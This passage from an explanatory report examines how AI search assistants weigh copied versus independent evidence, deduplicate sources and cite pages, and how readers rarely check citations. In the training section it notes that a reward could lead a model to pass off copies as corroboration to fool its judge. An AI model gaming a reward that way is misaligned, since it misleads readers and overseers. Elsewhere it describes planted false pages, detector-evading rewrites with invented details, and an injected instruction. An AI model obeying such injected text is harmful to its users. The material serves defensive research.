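Most of these models are at least a generation old. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested newer ones in October 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They also used problems with an exact right answer, so they could measure how far off each model's answer was.

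In each of 2,976 invented cases, two sources made three reports each about a yes-or-no fact, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. For example, two contractors might each send a haulier three reports on whether a bridge has reopened. If one contractor sent three people to look separately, their reports are three pieces of evidence, even though they come from the same firm. If one person looked and the firm sent that person's report three times, the three reports are one piece of evidence. In an intermediate case, three people might rely on the same faulty list but also make separate mistakes.

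The researchers measured this dependence as the correlation between two reports from the same source being right. It was 0 for separate observations and 1 for copies. The prompt included the correlation, the reports' reliability and each report's source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but a few cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. In the table, a weight of 1 is the value of one independent report. Errors are average squared distances from the correct probability.

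| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku 5.5's weight | Haiku 5.5's error | Its error when told to count each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

The last row shows double counting. Haiku 5.5 gave three copies a weight of 2.91, almost that of three independent reports. From even odds, the three copies should raise the probability to 65%, but a weight of 2.91 raises it to about 86%. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, repeated its starting probability in more than half of its answers, as if it had received no reports.

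Telling Haiku 5.5 to count each source only once nearly eliminated its error for pure copies, but tripled its error for separate observations because the model then discarded good evidence. The instruction did even more harm to the models that had been right without it. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed it in every case, and at a correlation of 0 their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, which is equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. A developer who adds this instruction needs to know how the model behaves without it and how often reports from one source are copies.

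The contrast between the models may partly reflect their settings. The researchers let Opus 5.5 and Sol reason at low effort before answering, but turned reasoning off for Haiku 5.5 and Luna. The prompts also contained everything needed for the calculation. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the researchers described the dependence in words and left out some of the figures. Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%, compared with 100% before. Some decline was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the information. Opus 5.5 still gave three partly dependent reports a weight of 1.86, where 1.70 was correct.

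At least two models from late 2026 can weigh copies properly when it is clear which sources are copies of which. A search assistant usually has to work that out from the pages.

### Why the studies disagree about repetition

Metales and colleagues found that identical reprints greatly changed the small models' answers when each copy carried a different outlet's name. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, the effect disappeared for Llama 3.2 and weakened for phi4. Kawada and Kellis found that models largely ignored an identical repeat, but they sent the same message from a tool twice, with no sign of a second source.

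The models' own knowledge also differed between the studies. Kawada and Kellis mostly used problems that a model could solve at least some of the time, so it could compare the message with its own answer. Metales and colleagues used claims about invented people, whose birthplaces a model can't work out. After seeing three copies of a claim, phi4 accepted 90% of the claims about invented people but only 24% of the false claims about well-known facts. A claim about a small bridge is much more like a claim about an invented person, because the model probably knows nothing about the bridge.

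Models seem to discount repetition mainly when it is obvious. GPT-5.5 handled repeated passages correctly but not a second paper from the same trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to three rewordings than to three identical copies. Discounting obvious repeats helps little with news on the web, where copies usually appear under different names and an attacker can reword them in seconds.

Models can also give too little weight to new evidence. Kawada and Kellis gave them two different messages that proposed the same answer. Together, the messages had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. There should be no shortfall if the messages come from independent sources.

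### Removing copies before the model judges

Some models ignore a note about copying, so a system can instead group the copies and show the model only the earliest report in each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. A false claim might appear in an article and its reprints, in an article and ten AI rewrites of it, or in two separate articles whose publishers had coordinated the lie. The table gives the share of claims that two models accepted.

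| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The gain is large, but removing copies also raised the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 rejected by ten percentage points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. The result for reprints also overstates how well the detector finds them. The researchers had picked articles that the detector had already identified as copies, so it was almost certain to find them again.

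In an earlier simulation, the researchers assumed that the detector would catch 92% of reprints, the rate they had measured on lightly edited copies. Removing the detected copies cut the share of false claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted from 63% to 47%, and Flash's from 75% to 65%. Flash improved less because it usually accepted a claim after a single report. Even a detector this good lets many attacks through, because an attacker needs only one copy to pass as a second source. If the detector has an independent 8% chance of missing each of ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

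Reworded copies defeat the text detector completely. Three models rewrote 200 articles, and it didn't link a single rewrite to its original. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on the names, dates and numbers in each report. If $E(o)$ is the set of these items in an earlier report and $E(r)$ the set in a later one, the later report's novelty is

$$N = \frac{\text{items in } E(r) \text{ that are not in } E(o)}{\text{all items in } E(r)}$$

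The system treats the later report as a copy if $N$ is below 0.4. Suppose a report on the haulier's bridge names the council and the bridge, and gives an 18-tonne limit and a date. If a rewrite keeps these four items and adds an engineer's name, one of its five items is new, so $N$ is 0.2 and the system treats it as a copy. If the attacker makes up three more details, four of the eight items are new. $N$ rises to 0.5, and the system counts the rewrite as a second source for the false claim.

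The test caught 91% of phi4's plain rewrites and 74% of its rewrites with invented details. It wrongly counted only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports as a single source. But it recognised only 17% of journalists' own versions of an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures. The test would therefore treat much ordinary copying in the news as independent reporting.

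Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) deliberately grouped records wrongly for six models in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. Splitting one group into several increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging groups that should have been separate reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

Coordinated sources are harder still to detect, because if each site writes its own article, there is no copied text to find. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they share errors, but didn't test these signals. Their models were given only the outlet's name and the claim, so the models couldn't use credits elsewhere in an article. An assistant that reads the whole page can sometimes use those credits, as Claude did when it traced the reports about Volnoye to the Russian defence ministry.

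### Training models to look for separate evidence roots

Developers could also train assistants to base their answers on sources with different evidence roots. Zhao and colleagues, who found too few independent sources behind a third of Yuanbao's answers, developed a scoring method for this. A judge checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, then whether at least two cited sources support it, and then whether those sources have different evidence roots. Later checks cover how the answer handles disagreement between sources. The judge stops at the first failure. An answer that fails the first check scores 1, and one that passes them all scores 7.

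The researchers tested judges on 1,160 examples made from real searches, with rewritten answers and some added documents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the correct score 38% of the time before training and 84% afterwards. The best untrained model, the far larger GLM-5.3-Flash, was correct 87% of the time. These rates cover the whole score, not just the question about evidence roots. They may also be too high, because the researchers discarded 138 examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored differently from the intended answer, and some of those may have been among the hardest.

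Next, they used the trained judge to reward another small model for its answers. The model couldn't search again, so it could improve only by making better use of the pages it had. On 512 questions, its average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, as scored by a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of that improvement had little to do with independence. The number of answers without a proper citation fell from 186 to 20, while the number that failed on evidence roots rose from 123 to 172, because many more answers reached that test. Among those that reached it, the failure rate fell from 43% to 35%, a much smaller improvement than the average score suggests.

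The reward could also encourage models to misrepresent copies. If all the pages that a search finds go back to one root, an honest answer can score at most 3, and a model can score higher only by presenting copies as corroboration without the judge noticing. Zhao and colleagues recognise this risk. An assistant that answers a question about the wording of a law by citing only the official text would score 2, even though it needs no other source. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

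### Does a second AI model give an independent check?

If the haulier doubts one assistant's answer, he might ask another. The second assistant may well find the same pages, as several apparently did with Thomas Germain's hot-dog article and the bixonimania hoax. Those cases don't show how often assistants rely on the same pages in general, because there was almost nothing else to find on either topic. But the haulier can compare the two assistants' links to see whether the second answer adds any evidence.

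Two models that reason perfectly will agree whenever they have the same evidence. Opus 5.5 and Sol come from rival companies, yet they gave practically identical probabilities in nearly all of the 2,976 cases that Shao and colleagues tested. Their agreement is good evidence that neither miscalculated, but it doesn't show whether the reports they were given were right.

The same problem appears with false reports. When Metales and colleagues presented each false claim in three different wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 80 claims and phi4 accepted 97% of them, so a majority vote of the three models would have accepted every claim.

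Some of the mistakes that models share come from the models themselves. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, *Correlated errors in large language models*, which found that the errors of larger and more accurate models are highly correlated, even when the models have different designs and come from different companies. The study predates Opus 5.5 and Sol, so it can't show how much those two models' errors overlap. Shao and colleagues' own test can't show this either, because both models got almost everything right.

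Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors overlap. Suppose each model gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, that figure falls to 94%, only slightly better than the 90% for one model alone. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that one of the two is wrong and the answer needs checking.

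Showing the second model the first one's answer weakens the check. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then presented it to that model as coming from outside. The models adopted it 65% to 99% of the time. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own typical error in 65% of trials, but other comparable wrong answers in only 6%. A second model is therefore least likely to reject an error it would have made itself.

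The second model may not even act on its own objections. When solving logic puzzles, the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong solutions they had rejected when asked only to check them. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking, then used all of them when solving the puzzles. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the results suggest asking the second model the original question without showing it the first answer, or asking it only whether that answer is correct.

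A second assistant is most useful when it searches differently and finds evidence that the first one missed, such as the engineer's report.

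## Do readers check citations, and what should an assistant tell them?

A link to the engineer's report would help the haulier only if he opened it, and people rarely open the links in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor their devices. They visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

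The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a click only if it was on one of the first three cited links and came straight after the search page. They also downloaded the search pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after most of the searches, so some people may have seen a different overview or none. Habits may have changed since then, and someone who asks for a long research report is probably more careful than someone looking up a film's release date. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for checking to be normal.

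People who saw an overview also clicked less on the ordinary results below it (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and they ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and type of query and for each person's habits. They don't prove that overviews cause people to stop reading, since Google may show overviews for questions that need less reading.

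### Trust in links that nobody opens

Citations affect readers even when readers don't open them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated ChatGPT's answers for trust from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when someone moved the mouse over it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got addresses drawn at random from other participants' questions.

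People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). In the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so any trust it added did not depend on what the cited page said. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the similar ratings suggest that a bad citation loses its advantage once someone looks at it.

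The experiment has some weaknesses. The "relevant" links were the top Google results for the finished answer, and nobody verified that they supported it. The main comparison treats about 3,000 ratings as separate observations, although each person gave about ten, so the result is less certain than it looks. Moving a mouse over a numeral is much less work than reading a page. People who checked gave lower ratings, but Ding and colleagues think they checked because they already had doubts, which is plausible.

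By Bayes' rule, a link that a reader hasn't opened should raise their confidence in a claim only if the assistant attaches links to true claims more often than to false ones. If the assistant cites a page after nearly every sentence, the presence of a link gives the reader almost no information about whether the claim is true.

Opening the link should change how confident the haulier is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and that cited pages support 70% of this assistant's true claims but only 20% of its false ones. If he finds that the page supports the claim, the odds that it is true rise from 4 to 1 to 14 to 1, or 93%. If it doesn't, they fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Without opening the page, he should stay at 80%, but the experiment suggests that the link alone would make him more confident.

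A reader who never clicks a citation could still benefit if others do. When thousands of people receive the same overview, even a 1% click rate means dozens of them open a source, and one might report a mistake. This argument is reasonable for popular questions but much weaker for a question about a small bridge, or for a chat assistant that writes a new answer each time, because nobody else may ever see the haulier's answer.

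### What each check costs

Low click rates are partly a sensible response to how long checking takes. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and the answers with in-text citations had nine on average. At two minutes per link, checking all nine would take 18 minutes, for an answer that takes perhaps one minute to read.

The haulier wants to know whether his 16-tonne lorry can cross, so he doesn't need to check the links about the start date and the buses. The table shows what he could do about the 18-tonne limit if the clerk had typed 18 instead of 13 and a newspaper and an online route guide had copied the figure. The times are rough guesses.

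| Step | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the notice and search it for "tonnes" | 1 minute | The page is missing or doesn't give the limit | The clerk's error, or a planted page |
| Find other reports and see where they got the figure | 10 minutes | The newspaper and the guide both copied the notice | The clerk's error, if everyone copied it |
| Ask the council for the engineer's report | A phone call and perhaps days of waiting | The engineer's figure is 13 tonnes | A mistake by the engineer |

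The assistant's link makes only the first step easier, and in this case that step doesn't reveal the error. The second step doesn't either, but it leads the haulier to the council, which has the report.

If someone had planted a page announcing that the bridge had reopened to all lorries, the second step would help most. Opening that page would only reassure him, but searching for the bridge's name would probably bring up the council's notice, which still gives a limit.

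The third step is worth the trouble if a mistake would do enough harm. If a collapsed bridge would cost the haulier £200,000, and he puts the chance that the limit is wrong at one in 1,000, his expected loss is £200, not counting the danger to the driver. That easily justifies a phone call to check the limit, though not one to check when the diversion signs went up.

### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers tend to look up who is behind a website before reading it closely. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew's *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) compared how 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on a site and read it closely, and its logo or official-looking domain name often misled them. The fact-checkers scanned the site briefly, then opened new tabs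 to find out what others had written about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it. Both sites look professional. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while many historians thought both were reliable and most students preferred the College's. The difference between the two organisations is easy to find on other sites but hard to detect from the organisations' own sites.

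Schools can teach lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues studied 499 high-school students in one district. Students whose teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on the method improved more at judging online sources than a comparison group did.

In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024). The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality results. The researchers attribute it to data voids, which are topics on which search engines find little reliable information.

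These results are compatible because fact-checkers investigate the publisher and look for better sources, while someone who pastes a false headline into a search engine tends to find copies of the story. The haulier would do better to search for the bridge and the council than for "bridge reopens to all lorries".

A lack of other reports can also suggest that a claim is false. If Thomas Germain's hot-dog contest had been real, somebody else should have covered it, though a real change to a small bridge's weight limit could easily go unreported.

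Lateral reading is best at exposing unreliable publishers, so it won't help much in catching the clerk's error. What others have written about the council would correctly suggest that it is the right authority on its own bridges. SIFT, a method that the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield teaches, therefore adds a step for tracing a claim to its original context. Here, that step leads to the engineer's report.

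### What developers ask of their assistants

Since few readers will check the citations, much depends on what the assistant puts in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic also uses its description, a constitution for Claude, in training.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to evaluate search results and documents, and to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It also asks Claude to treat instructions it finds in a document as information, not as commands it must follow.

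The rule about instructions protects against a page with hidden text such as "tell the user that this bridge is safe", but not against a page that gives the wrong weight limit, because a false statement isn't an instruction. Scepticism about poor websites helps more, but the council's website isn't poor, and an attacker can make a planted page look respectable.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be calibrated, expressing no more and no less confidence than it has, even where this puts it at odds with official bodies. An official notice therefore doesn't automatically justify certainty. They also want Claude never to try to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature".

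That principle could apply to citations, although the constitution's section on honesty gives no specific rule for them. Three links under one claim suggest three sources. If Claude has noticed that two of the pages were copied from the third, showing all three without comment would be misleading, even though each page supports the claim. If Claude hasn't noticed, it isn't trying to mislead anyone, so the principle doesn't help the reader. Nor does it help when Claude answers from memory and then picks a citation, if nothing in its reasoning shows that the answer came first.

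Askell and colleagues say Anthropic might give Claude more specific guidelines on some subjects, including how to weight search results. They add that Anthropic may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders can't tell whether it has any rules about copies or single sources.

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its chat apps. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, requires Claude to tell the user when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact that it gives. If Claude has no real basis for an answer, it should admit that it doesn't know. These rules are in a passage about the limits of Claude's training data, and the passage mostly recommends web search as the remedy. The instructions don't define what counts as verifying something once Claude has searched, and they don't include a rule on how to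 cite the pages that a search returns.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand things and choose for themselves. An answer that shows where a claim came from would serve both values, but they are too general to settle how much an assistant should disclose about its sources.

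The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec probably doesn't change much here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. His commentary on the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives some idea of the earlier rules. He lists untrusted data below every kind of instruction, to be ignored by default. This must mean that the model ignores any orders in the data, because it couldn't answer from a web page if it ignored the contents. He also lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest rank of instruction, while the rule against lying ranks higher.

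Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. For sources, an obvious case would be a conspiracy website, and a difficult one would be a genuine council notice that three other pages have copied and nobody has checked.

OpenAI gives developers more concrete advice, which is that a model should cite only sources that directly support the text, but this advice doesn't cover sources that are copies of one another.

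The general documents are very unspecific, which seems to matter for citations. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody anticipated, but they grant that rules make violations easier to identify. That seems a strong reason to have at least one rule for citations. An auditor could test whether an assistant mentions that all its cited pages rely on one source, whereas testing for a "misleading implicature" would take much longer and lead to more arguments.

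### Reporting the evidence in the answer

An assistant could tell the haulier about its evidence in several ways.

| Approach | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| State the claim and add three links | "The limit is 18 tonnes." |
| Name the common origin | "The limit is 18 tonnes, according to the council. The newspaper and the route guide took the figure from its notice." |
| Mark a claim without a source | "The diversion adds six miles, but none of the pages I found gives the distance." |
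| Quote the passage | "The notice reads: 'No vehicles over 18 tonnes.'" |
| Attribute the claim instead of stating it as fact | "The council's notice gives a limit of 18 tonnes. I haven't found the engineer's report." |

When an assistant names the common origin of its sources, a reader who never clicks learns most of what ten minutes of tracing would have shown him. Claude's answer about Volnoye did this by noting that every report cited the Russian defence ministry. But software misses most of the rewrites journalists make of agency stories, so an assistant will sometimes present copies as separate sources. Readers might also take the note as a reason to reject the claim, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when told that reports were copies. The note should therefore make clear that the council's figure still counts as one piece of evidence.

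An assistant may not be able to tell which claims came from memory, especially if it learned a fact in training and then found it on a page it retrieved. It can more safely report that it found no page supporting a claim, because a reader or a judge can check that. But readers may then assume that every unmarked claim is well supported, when the page cited for it may only cover the same topic.

Quoting the supporting passage saves the reader the most work. But a quotation can leave out an exception on a later page, and a quotation from a planted page looks as convincing as one from a genuine page. Copyright is another obstacle. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 forbid it to reproduce passages from books and articles, even in part. Taken literally, this rule would stop Claude from quoting the newspaper's sentence about the bridge, though perhaps not the council's notice.

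Attributing a claim takes only a few words, and the attributed statement is accurate even when the source is wrong. "The council's notice gives a limit of 18 tonnes" is still true after the clerk's error is discovered. Attribution also helps with weak sources, because a reader who learns that a claim comes from the winner's own website has an obvious reason to doubt it. Some readers will remember the number and forget the attribution, but they are no worse off than if the assistant had stated the number as fact.

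Leaving out a claim has a much bigger downside than attributing it to its source. Suppose an assistant finds 100 claims that each have only one source, and 90 of them are true. If it leaves them all out, it avoids ten false claims but also withholds 90 true ones. If it attributes them instead, the reader gets all 100 and knows which source each one depends on. Leaving a claim out makes more sense when the source is very poor and acting on a false claim would do serious harm.

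Longer answers can also bury the important warning, much as Meta AI did in NPR's test. One extra 15-word sentence for each of nine citations adds 135 words, which could double the length of a short answer. Anthropic's instructions call for brief caveats, and unnecessary warnings count as a fault under the constitution. That is reasonable for the six-mile diversion, but a model trained to avoid caveats may also omit the one about the weight limit.

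Readers may also learn to ignore warnings that are usually false alarms. Suppose five of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it puts a warning on 50 answers, including all five wrong ones, only one warning in ten is on a wrong answer. If it can put warnings on just ten answers and still catch four of the five errors, four warnings in ten are on wrong answers. The second policy misses one error, but gives readers much more reason to take its warnings seriously.

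Readers can benefit when an assistant expresses doubt. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that they relied less on the AI's wrong answers, though they still relied on some. Less personal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

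That was a single session, so it can't show whether people would still notice the phrase after seeing it every day for a month. A general expression of doubt also doesn't tell the haulier what to check. If the assistant tells him that the only source for the limit is the council's notice and that it couldn't find the engineer's report, he knows to phone the council and ask for the report.
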